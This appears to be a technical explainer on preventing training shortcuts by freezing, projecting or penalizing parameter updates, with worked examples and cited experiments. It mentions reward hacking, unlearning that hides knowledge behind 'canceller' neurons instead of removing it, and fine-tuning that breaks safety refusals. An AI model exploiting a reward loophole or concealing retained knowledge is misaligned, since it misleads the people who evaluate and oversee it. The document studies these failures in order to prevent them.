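# Closing Shortcuts by Restricting What an Optimizer May Change

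## What a shortcut is and how limiting updates can close it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model has billions of them, and they determine how likely the model is to produce any given text in reply to any given input. Developers define an objective, which is a number that measures how well the model performs, and a procedure called an optimizer changes the parameters step by step to improve that number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process in which the algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the network's units when the model makes mistakes.

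Almost all optimizers for neural networks are variants of gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which estimates, for each parameter, how much the objective would change if only that parameter moved slightly. It then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that improves the objective. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move. An objective to be minimized is usually called the loss.

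Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text and then adapt it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the optimizer makes answers with high rewards more likely.

A shortcut is a change that satisfies the stated objective without producing the result its designers wanted. An objective usually specifies what a model should output but not what should happen inside it, so many parameter settings can reach the same score, including some the designers would reject if they could see them. One remedy is to limit which changes the optimizer may make, so that the shortcut is unavailable and the intended change is the easiest one left.

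### Where the idea comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of shortcuts, predates today's language models. It groups various machine-learning failures under one name and illustrates them with a small experiment in which a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned where the object was and ignored its shape.

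At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favours shape, although people who look at them assume it is the intended rule. Larger systems fail in the same way. Image classifiers have recognized cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. One pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and poorly elsewhere, because it had learned to detect a metal token that identified the hospital, and hospitals differed in their rates of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues also count reward hacking as a shortcut, and give the example of a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose.

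They explain this as a kind of least effort, in which training tends to arrive at the solution that is easiest to learn. Which solution is easiest depends on the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimizer. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut. Choosing such a network closes the shortcut by construction, since it removes the means of exploiting position without changing the objective or the images.

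Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that the trained network follows. This report uses the term for a change to an existing model. The difference matters because a model already has knowledge, skills and refusal behavior before fine-tuning, and two changes that produce the same new score can affect these very differently.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on some question is w1 + w2. At the start, w1 = 3 represents stored knowledge and w2 = 0 represents unused capacity. Someone wants to remove the knowledge, so they train the model to reduce the squared output, (w1 + w2)², to zero.

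The gradient with respect to either weight is 2(w1 + w2), so the update does not depend on which weight holds the knowledge. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step subtracts 0.6 from both weights, leaving 2.4 and −0.6. The second subtracts 0.36, leaving 2.04 and −0.96. Since both weights always fall by the same amount, the gap between them stays at 3, and the output reaches zero only at w1 = 1.5, w2 = −1.5. Training ends there, with half the knowledge still in w1 and w2 cancelling it. If later training on another task happens to return w2 to 0, the output rises to 1.5.

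Every point where w1 = −w2 gives a perfect score, including the intended solution at (0, 0). The shortcut is about 2.1 units from the starting point, closer than the intended solution, which is 3 units away. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that for linear models with more parameters than constraints, and a loss such as squared error, gradient descent that reaches a perfect score always ends at the perfect solution nearest to its starting point, whatever the learning rate. The paper extends this result to training under fixed linear constraints, where gradient descent ends at the nearest perfect solution the constraints allow. Freezing w2 at its current value of 0 is such a constraint, and it leaves w1 = 0 as the only way to bring the output to zero.

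| What training may do | Final w1 | Final w2 | Output | Output if w2 later returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Change both weights freely | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change both, with a penalty on total distance moved | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change both, with movement in w2 nine times as costly | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Change w1 only (w2 frozen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
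| Change w2 only (w1 frozen) | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Discouraging movement in w2, without forbidding it, mostly closes the shortcut. In the fourth row of results, movement in w2 counts nine times as much in the squared distance, which for plain gradient descent amounts to giving w2 one-ninth of w1's learning rate, and a tenth of the knowledge survives. Penalizing movement in both weights equally does not close the shortcut. In the third row, the loss includes the squared distance from the starting weights, and the weights stop partway along the old path, leaving some output and sharing the change in the same proportion as before. A restriction closes a shortcut only if it limits the shortcut more than the intended change.

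The last row is the worst result in the table. Freezing the wrong weight forces the optimizer to rely entirely on the canceller, which leaves the knowledge fully intact. The score is still perfect, so nobody could tell this result from success by looking at the output.

Real networks are not linear, and engineers have no label marking which weights hold knowledge, so how much of the example carries over is partly an empirical question. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that plain fine-tuning by gradient descent implicitly finds solutions close to the pretrained model. Other optimizers have different tendencies. Gunasekar and colleagues found that with AdaGrad, which adapts each weight's learning rate during training, the end point also depends on the step size.

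There is also direct evidence that the update rule alone can change what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network from identical starting weights on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. They varied only the optimizer and tuned the settings for each. Networks trained with Shampoo, which partly accounts for how weights interact, retained more of the earlier tasks than those trained with two common optimizers that treat each weight separately. The networks are tiny and the paper offers the experiments as illustrations, but they support its main point that when a loss has many solutions, the update rule partly determines which one the network reaches.

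### The design pattern

To use this method, an engineer identifies the change that training is supposed to make and the easier substitute that would score as well, then forbids or discourages parameter changes that the substitute needs but the intended change does not. The engineer can forbid changes by freezing parameters or by projection, which removes from each update every component outside (or inside) a chosen set of directions. The usual way to discourage changes is to add a penalty to the objective, which is a term that worsens the score when those changes occur.

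The final condition in the third step is the hardest to meet. In the two-weight example, the substitute needs w2 and the intended change does not, so freezing w2 blocks only the substitute. When both depend on the same parameters, a restriction strong enough to stop the substitute will also stop the intended change. Freezing the right weights can also fail to preserve what they compute because, as Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?*, updates elsewhere can change their inputs. There may also be substitutes the engineer has not named, and closing one shortcut can lead the optimizer to another (displacement). *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even updates that initially avoid protected directions can later curve back into them.

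### The two other remedies

The more familiar responses to a shortcut change what the optimizer works on without restricting its updates. One is to change the objective so that the shortcut no longer scores well. In the two-weight example, an objective that measured w1² directly would have a single solution for w1, and a canceller would not help. This is the best remedy when someone can measure the result they want, but often nobody can. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for working on the updates because the true objective for complex reasoning tasks is only partly specified, which makes a perfect reward model very hard to build. A penalty on the updates also changes the objective, but it depends on how the parameters have moved, while a better reward or loss depends on what the model does.

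The other remedy is to change the data. In the example, we can add a second question whose output is w1 alone and train that output to zero as well. Now w1 must be 0, so the original question forces w2 to be 0 too. In the stars and moons example, we can scatter the shapes over the whole picture. This works when someone knows which cases would distinguish the two solutions and can collect them. More data of the same kind helps little because, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, shortcut opportunities rarely disappear with scale. Deleting the cue can also fail. They cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have fixed the bias because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

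A milder version keeps all the data but gives less weight to examples that encourage the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) explains that this may not be enough, because a smaller weight shrinks a bad example's gradient without changing its direction. The paper's method therefore also projects the harmful component out of the gradient, which combines a data remedy with a restriction on updates.

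A better objective requires a measure of the wanted result, and better data requires examples on which the intended solution and the shortcut give different outputs. Restricting updates requires neither, but it does require some idea of where in the model the shortcut would form, and the table shows how much harm a bad guess can do. Pascanu and colleagues raise the broader objection that hand-designed biases in the learning rule seem the wrong way to get good behaviour and that relying on data might be better. They answer that every optimizer already has biases, so the choice is whether to make them explicit. They also give a practical argument that applies to most people who adapt a large model, who can no longer change its architecture but can change how they fine-tune it.

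### Four uses

Engineers have tried the pattern on four kinds of training, and the shortcut looks different in each.

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The shortcut is to add a canceller, as in the two-weight example. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Erase or Hide?* that widely used methods create neurons that suppress an answer while the neurons that encode it stay largely intact.

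In reinforcement learning, a shortcut is reward hacking. The model exploits a loophole that raises the proxy reward (the score that training optimizes), while the true reward (a separate measure of whether the model did the intended task) stalls or falls.

When someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmless data, the data contains no examples of refusing a dangerous request, so the loss doesn't penalize an update that improves the new task but breaks refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples.

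In model editing, which rewrites a single fact in a model, the shortcut is to link the subject to the new answer and ignore the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also answered "English" when asked to complete a sentence about what her mother language is *not*. This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that limiting updates closes shortcuts, because editing methods already change only a few parameters, chosen for how effectively they steer the output. Liu and colleagues argue that this narrowness encourages the shortcut.

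## Three ways to limit an update: freezing, projection and penalties

Freezing, projection and penalties each make a small change to the optimizer's update rule. Plain gradient descent replaces θ with θ − ηg at every step, where θ is the list of all the model's weights, g is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate.

### Freezing

Freezing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, a list with a 0 for each weight to hold and a 1 for each weight to train:

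θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Under plain gradient descent, a weight whose mask entry is 0 never changes during training. In the two-weight example, the mask (1, 0) freezes w2, so the optimizer cannot build a canceller.

A mask either freezes a weight or leaves it free to change. This is crude when a behaviour depends on a combination of thousands of weights, each of which also contributes to other behaviours. Projection can block changes to that combination while still letting the individual weights move.

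### Projection

A direction in weight space specifies how much each weight moves relative to the others. The direction (1, −1), for instance, raises w1 and lowers w2 by the same amount. Suppose an engineer has k directions, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. Then Uᵀg measures how much of the gradient lies along each direction, and UUᵀg is the part of the gradient inside the subspace they span. The engineer can remove that part or keep nothing else:

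remove: θ ← θ − η (g − UUᵀg)

keep: θ ← θ − η UUᵀg

Removal blocks updates along k directions, while the keep rule allows updates only along k trusted directions, so the keep rule is far stricter when k is small (the section on reinforcement learning explains where trusted directions come from). Freezing is the special case in which each column of U represents a single weight. For example, removal with U = (0, 1)ᵀ has the same effect as the mask (1, 0).

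Projection helps only if the directions separate the shortcut from the intended change. In the two-weight example, the gradient always points along (1, 1). Keeping only that direction leaves the update unchanged, so the canceller still forms, and removing it stops training.

U usually comes from singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix M as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are input directions, the uᵢ are output directions, and the σᵢ are strengths in decreasing order. If M is a layer's weight matrix, each term takes the component of the layer's input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The columns of U are the first k of the uᵢ, which capture at least as much of M as any other k directions.

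The projection protects different things depending on which matrix the engineer decomposes. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) decomposes the difference between a safety-trained model and its base model. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen et al., 2026) decomposes the pretrained weights, so it needs no data from earlier training. Other methods, including null-space editing (covered in a later section), use gradients or layer inputs recorded on earlier tasks.

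Because a layer's weights form a matrix, projection can act on its output side, its input side or both. Chavan and colleagues replace each update ΔW with

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and V holds the top input directions. The left factor stops the update from writing anything along a protected output direction. The right factor stops it from responding to a protected input direction. Together they guarantee that the layer treats protected inputs exactly as it did before training. With the left factor alone, a protected input could still produce a new output in an unprotected direction.

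Chavan and colleagues protected the top 99% of directions in each matrix while fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on four subjects separately. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average on five general benchmarks from 81.0 to 37.6. With projection the average was 79.6, and accuracy on the new subjects was nearly the same (75.7% against 75.8%). Both methods used the same learning rate, so ordinary fine-tuning might have lost less if it had been better tuned. Projection worked less well on an older 7-billion-parameter model learning science questions. The free 1% of directions was too small to fit the task, and when the researchers freed 10%, the model forgot about as much as under ordinary fine-tuning.

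### Penalties on distance

The simplest penalty is the squared distance from the starting weights θ⁰:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient of the extra term is λ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰), so it pulls each weight back in proportion to how far it has moved. This penalty failed to close the shortcut in the two-weight table because λ is the same for every weight.

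Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each spring its own stiffness. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for a network that has learned task A and must now learn task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here θᴬ is the list of weights after task A, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which is the average, over task A's data, of the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. EWC uses a bell curve centred on θᴬ, with precision Fᵢ along weight i, to approximate how plausible each setting of the weights is given task A's data. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty. Near a minimum, Fᵢ also matches the second derivative of task A's loss, so the penalty estimates how much changing the weights would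 harm performance on task A, ignoring interactions between weights. For the image classifiers in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 training images were enough to estimate Fᵢ.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two penalties on handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task properly. EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. On sequences of ten Atari games, an agent trained by plain gradient descent never learned to play more than one, while an agent with EWC learned several.

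Fisher information measures how sensitive the output is to a weight, not how much knowledge the weight holds. In the two-weight example, the output is w1 + w2, so it is equally sensitive to both. If an engineer computed Fisher information on the question to be unlearned, EWC would penalize changes to both weights equally, and the result would be the same failure as before. EWC would help only if the Fisher information came from another task that depends on w2 but not on w1.

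### The KL penalty

It is also possible to penalize changes in what the model outputs. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen reference model:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for that reply, and E averages over replies drawn from π_θ. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. This penalty does not limit the weights themselves. Two sets of weights that behave identically on the chosen prompts receive the same penalty, so a canceller that does not change those outputs adds no penalty.

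Chavan and colleagues tried the KL penalty as an alternative to projection. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions, its benchmark average fell from 78.0 to 23.6 without a penalty, and to 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6 with penalty strengths (β) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The strongest penalty also cut accuracy on the financial questions from 73.4% to 66.0%. The penalty probably failed partly because they measured the divergence only on responses to the fine-tuning prompts, where drift in coding or general knowledge would not show. They tested only one model at three strengths, and their results do not rule out a KL penalty computed on broader text.

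### A penalty in the two-weight example

Suppose the engineer has correctly identified w2 as the weight to discourage and adds a penalty of 0.1 × w2²/2. If we halve the squared output as well, to keep the arithmetic tidy, the loss is

½(w1 + w2)² + ½ × 0.1 × w2²

The penalty makes (0, 0), the intended solution, the only minimum, whereas without it every point with w1 = −w2 was a minimum. In theory, this closes the shortcut.

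Training takes a long time to get there. The gradient is (w1 + w2, w1 + 1.1w2), and the path it produces is the sum of two parts. These shrink independently at rates of about 2.05 and 0.049, the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The fast part makes up nearly all of the initial output. The slow part is stored knowledge paired with a canceller, and it shrinks about forty times more slowly.

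With a learning rate of 0.1, the output falls from 3 to 0.08 in 24 steps, leaving w1 at 1.41 and w2 at −1.33. The squared output has dropped by more than 99.9%, so stopping there would seem reasonable, but almost half the knowledge is still in w1. Getting w1 below 0.1 takes about 565 steps. A soft penalty with early stopping therefore leaves the shortcut in place.

Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 10 helps, bringing w1 down to about 0.09 by the time the output reaches 0.08. But a larger coefficient limits the step size, and at 100, training diverges with the same learning rate, whereas freezing w2 avoids both problems.

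### Implementation errors that reopen a closed route

The update rules above assume plain gradient descent. Most engineers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which can move weights in directions that the gradient does not contain. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of its squared gradient. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step (weight decay).

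Adam's division breaks projection because it rescales each coordinate separately. If an engineer protects the direction (1, 2), every projected gradient points along (2, −1) or its opposite. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, which turns (2, −1) into (1, −1). A tenth of that step's squared length lies along the protected direction. Masking avoids this error because rescaling a zero gives zero.

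To measure the leak, Chavan and colleagues trained a small language model for 60 Adam steps on eight easy sentence completions, with 99% of directions protected. They recorded how much of the weight change ended up in protected directions and how much the loss rose on unrelated sentences.

| Where the projection acts | Share of change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
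| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| On the gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| On the gradient and on the step Adam produces | 0% | 3.28 |
| Only on the step Adam produces | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting both the gradient and Adam's finished step does worse than projecting only the step, because Adam then computes its step sizes from projected gradients, which leave out most of the original gradient.

Other setups leak less into the protected subspace. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traced a self-driving planner trained with AdamW and found 10.4% of one group of updates inside the protected subspace, although the projected gradient there was practically zero. In a smaller test, plain gradient descent did not leak. The paper rules out momentum as the cause because an average of projected gradients stays in the allowed subspace as long as that subspace is fixed. *Hyperbolic Multimodal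 Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about momentum, but claims only approximate preservation under AdamW because AdamW rescales each coordinate separately and takes steps of finite size. If the subspace changes during training, the stored averages no longer match it, and *OASIS* (2026) describes a way to transfer them to the new directions.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) had already reported that earlier projection methods all used plain gradient descent, and that game-playing agents forgot their earlier games when Adam processed the projected gradients. It proposed the same remedy of projecting Adam's output. Chavan and colleagues describe a method published in 2026 that still projects the gradient before AdamW.

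Freezing fails in a different way, because a weight whose gradient is zero can still change if the optimizer applies weight decay or has momentum stored for it. *ConSense* (2025), a method for recognizing human activity from Wi-Fi signals, sets the gradients of chosen weights to zero to keep them fixed, which works only if neither applies. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) added vocabulary for Indian languages to an existing model and trained only the new entries, setting the gradients of the old ones to zero. AdamW's weight decay still shrank the old entries by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, fell from the original model's 79% to 34%, where guessing gives 25%.

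The effect of weight decay depends on how it is applied. *Spec2Weights* (2026) works this out for weights whose loss gradient would otherwise always be zero. AdamW shrinks these weights by a fixed fraction per step. If the decay is instead a penalty in the loss that Adam minimizes, it supplies their only gradient, and Adam scales that gradient up until each weight moves by about the full learning rate at every step.

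Momentum can keep moving a frozen weight if freezing begins partway through training or the mask changes. An example in a PyTorch forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, shows Adam moving a weight from −2.61 to −3.19 on a step whose gradient is exactly zero. According to *ANCORA* (2026), such drift lasts for about ten steps. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits an AdamW step exactly into the change the stored averages would produce alone, what the current gradient adds, and what weight decay adds. An engineer can use this split to find out what is moving a supposedly frozen weight.

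In PyTorch, the optimizer skips a block of weights that has no gradient but still takes a step for one whose gradient is zero. Removing the gradient therefore works only for freezing a whole block. Raj and colleagues needed to freeze only some rows within a block, so they copied those rows before each step, restored them afterwards and checked that every bit matched. More generally, a mask or projection can be applied to the difference between the weights before and after the optimizer's step, so that it also covers the effects of rescaling, weight decay and momentum.

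Adam's rescaling also distorts penalties. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by the same running average as the task's gradient, so the penalty's strength varies between weights and over time, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) points out. *CAST* (2025) notes that when weight decay is applied this way, weights with larger gradients are penalized less. This makes it harder to close a shortcut, since the weights that training pushes hardest are often the ones the penalty should restrain. Applying the penalty as a separate step outside Adam, as AdamW does with weight decay, avoids the problem.

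An engineer can also project at the wrong time. Projecting once, after training, removes part of the update when the optimizer can no longer compensate. In the two-weight example, undoing the change to w2 after unrestricted training gives (1.5, 0), whereas holding w2 fixed at every step gives (0, 0). Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates, so their results do not establish what projection during training would do.

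### Why low-rank adapters are not enough

Many people who fine-tune large models already restrict the updates, usually to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product to it, ΔW = (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 16, the change to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns has at most 16 independent directions.

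A limit on rank restricts the number of directions in the change, but training still determines which directions those are and how far the weights move along them. In the two-weight example, the shortcut changes the weights by (−1.5, −1.5) and the intended solution changes them by (−3, 0). Each change is along a single direction, so any limit on rank that allows one also allows the other.

The driving experiments show that limiting the number of trainable weights provides little protection. Training a planner on one group of scenes badly damaged its performance on others. Li and colleagues found that LoRA caused 0.74 to 1.07 times as much damage as full fine-tuning. A different type of adapter caused 1.75 to 2.49 times as much damage as full fine-tuning, despite training only 0.61% as many weights. Adding projection to the adapters removed nearly all of the damage.

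Even a hand-picked subspace may control only how much a model changes. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay in the main directions of earlier safety training. Maths training then improved maths more than it did with random directions, and harmful training made the model more harmful. Those directions strongly affected both kinds of behaviour.

### Comparing the three

Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) compared freezing directly with EWC in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*. They trained a model to reconstruct brain scans from four clinical groups in turn, ending with tumour patients. One version froze the modules that mattered most for earlier groups, and another used EWC. After the tumour stage, reconstruction quality on the three earlier groups was 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3 decibels with freezing (higher is better) and 10.1, 8.3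 and 13.2 with EWC. By the paper's measure of peak forgetting, EWC did worse than no protection, losing 10.2 decibels against 5.9, while freezing lost 0.03. However, in a version of the model that took two scans at once, freezing lowered structural similarity to 0.69, from 0.80 without protection.

Projection usually restricts learning less than freezing does, because it can leave every weight partly free, but the restriction grows as it protects more. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of old and new tasks overlap substantially. Protected directions also accumulate. By the fourth of seven training stages, they had filled one side of the driving planner's adapters, and the projected gradient was exactly zero for about half the adapters' weights. Those weights were effectively frozen, although the planner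 still learned new scenes no worse than it did without projection. Recomputing the directions during training frees some room but gives up the guarantee. When Chavan and colleagues did so every ten steps on financial questions, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.3% and the benchmark average fell from 82.3 to 75.7.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost to learning | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
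| Freezing | Chosen weights keep their exact values | High if the new task needs those weights | Which weights to hold |
| Projection | No movement along chosen directions, if applied to the finished step while the directions stay fixed | Low until protected directions overlap with what the task needs | A matrix to decompose: weights, a past update, or gradients or inputs from old data |
| Distance penalty, including EWC | Nothing exact; large moves cost more | Adjustable, but a strong penalty slows or blocks learning | Starting weights and a coefficient; for EWC, also data from the old task |
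| KL penalty | Nothing about the weights; large changes in output on the sampled prompts cost more | Adjustable | A reference model, and prompts that cover the behaviour to keep |

The methods with exact guarantees also do the most harm when they restrict the wrong thing, as the two-weight table showed for freezing w1, while a weak penalty on the wrong weight does little harm.

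## Choosing which parameters to hold fixed

Outside the two-weight example, nobody knows in advance which weights hold the knowledge and which could become cancellers. Engineers therefore run some sample inputs through the model, score every weight, and use the ranking to decide which weights to freeze.

Whether to freeze the highest- or lowest-scoring weights depends on the aim. To protect an ability, an engineer scores the weights by their importance to that ability and freezes the top ones. (The section on fine-tuning covers the search for neurons and subspaces that matter for safety.) To remove knowledge, the engineer scores the weights by their importance to that knowledge, trains the top ones and freezes the rest, so that weights the knowledge doesn't use cannot learn to cancel its effect. Freezing the top weights when trying to remove knowledge produces the result in the last row of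 the two-weight table.

### Scores that estimate the effect of removing a weight

Signed attribution multiplies a weight by the gradient of the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

Aᵢ = θᵢ × ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ

The product estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the weight were zero. A positive score means the weight supports the answer, and a negative score means the weight suppresses it. Yang and colleagues used a version of this score to tell neurons that encode an answer from neurons that hide it. They multiplied the gradient by each neuron's activation rather than by a weight.

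They also use the gradient of the probability itself, which equals the probability times the gradient of the log-probability. For a single answer, this only changes the gradient's scale. Across many answers, it gives little weight to those that already have low probability under the model, including any that unlearning has just suppressed, so the log-probability is safer for comparing a model before and after unlearning.

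Signed attribution is a linear estimate that treats each weight as if the others stayed fixed. Averaging scores across a prompt can also hide an effect, because a neuron may support the answer at one word and suppress it at another. Yang and colleagues avoid this by recording each neuron's highest and lowest scores over the prompt.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, use the absolute value. They wanted to prune networks, which means setting weights to zero to make a network smaller, before training had even begun. They imagine a gate on each weight that is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. The derivative of the loss L with respect to that gate is the weight times its gradient, and the score is its size as a share of the total:

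sᵢ = |θᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ| / Σₖ |θₖ ∂L/∂θₖ|

SNIP ignores the sign of a connection's effect on the loss because a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping for later training. For closing shortcuts, the sign is the most useful part, since without it a connection that carries knowledge and one that suppresses it can get the same score. SNIP also becomes less informative on a fully trained network, where the gradient of the average loss is close to zero.

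Wanda, another pruning score, needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight from input j to output i of a layer as

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample text. The inputs matter because large language models have a few features about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of these can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere. When they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, and to 46.9% when they ranked weights by size alone. Wanda estimates how much a weight contributes to its own layer's output, and ignores what later layers do with that output. *Wanda++* (2025) cites a follow-up in which adding the gradient improved the score.

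### Scores that estimate the effect of moving a weight

Attribution, SNIP and Wanda all assign a score of zero to a weight whose value is zero, since removing it would change nothing. But training can move a zero weight as easily as any other. Fisher information and drift-value do not depend directly on a weight's current size, which makes them better suited to protecting an ability.

The exact definition of the Fisher diagonal contains two averages:

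Fᵢ = E over x, E over y drawn from p(y|x), of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The outer average is over inputs and the inner average is over answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Many implementations use only the correct answer from the dataset, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Some popular libraries also sum the gradients of a batch before squaring, so opposing gradients cancel.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these versions by using EWC to train an image classifier on five tasks in turn. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 84.6% with the exact calculation on only 500 examples, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batched version and 69.5% without EWC. It therefore seems better to save computing time by using fewer examples than by approximating the gradients. On an easier benchmark,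 all versions could reach about the same accuracy, but the batched one needed a penalty coefficient orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Copying a coefficient from another paper is risky for this reason.

Aguilar derives drift-value from a simpler observation. In a layer y = Wx, adding δ to the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i by δxⱼ, whatever the weight's current value. If every weight moves by about the same amount in a random direction, which roughly describes Adam, the expected squared disturbances add up, and each weight's share is proportional to

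πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² × E[xⱼ²]

Here rᵢ² measures how strongly a change in output i propagates through the next activation function and weight matrix. The Fisher score has a similar form, because the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output i. Drift-value replaces gᵢ² with rᵢ², which can be computed in a single forward pass without labels. The drawback is that drift-value measures how much an output would change but not whether the change would be harmful.

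The table applies the five scores to the two-weight model, using its output in place of the log-probability and leaving SNIP unnormalized.

| Score | w1 and w2 at the start | w1 and w2 after the canceller forms | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attribution | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and −1.5 | Curvature, interactions between weights |
| SNIP | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | The same, and the sign |
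| Wanda | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | The sign, and everything after the layer |
| Fisher diagonal | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | The sign, interactions between weights |
| Drift-value | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | The sign, interactions, and effects on the loss |

Only signed attribution identifies w2 as a canceller, and only after it has become one. At the start, w2 looks like any other unused weight. An engineer who wants to prevent a canceller therefore has to freeze every weight that might become one, or keep checking signed attribution during training.

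### Why a frozen weight can still compute something new

Suppose one weight, a = 1, multiplies an input of 1, and a second weight, b = 2, multiplies the result. The output is 2. If we freeze b and training changes a to 1.5, the output becomes 3, because b still doubles its input but that input is now 1.5 instead of 1.

Aguilar tested how much this matters using VGG-8, a small image classifier. After learning to classify photographs, the network had to learn to read house-number digits with either 40% or 70% of its units frozen. In one version, Aguilar cut every connection from a trainable unit to a frozen one but kept the connections in the other direction, so the new task could still use the old features.

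The experiment compared three ways of choosing the frozen units: removal-value, DEFT and random selection. Removal-value scores each unit as Nc/(E − c), where c is the unit's capacity (the size of its outgoing weights times its root-mean-square activation), N is the number of units in the layer, and E is their total capacity. Within a layer, this gives the same order as capacity alone, so the formula matters only when comparing units across layers. DEFT, an earlier method, removes units one at a time, weakest first, and records the effect of each removal.

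| How the frozen 70% was chosen | Old-task accuracy, connections kept | Old-task accuracy, connections cut |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| DEFT | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| Removal-value | 5.6% | 57.3% |

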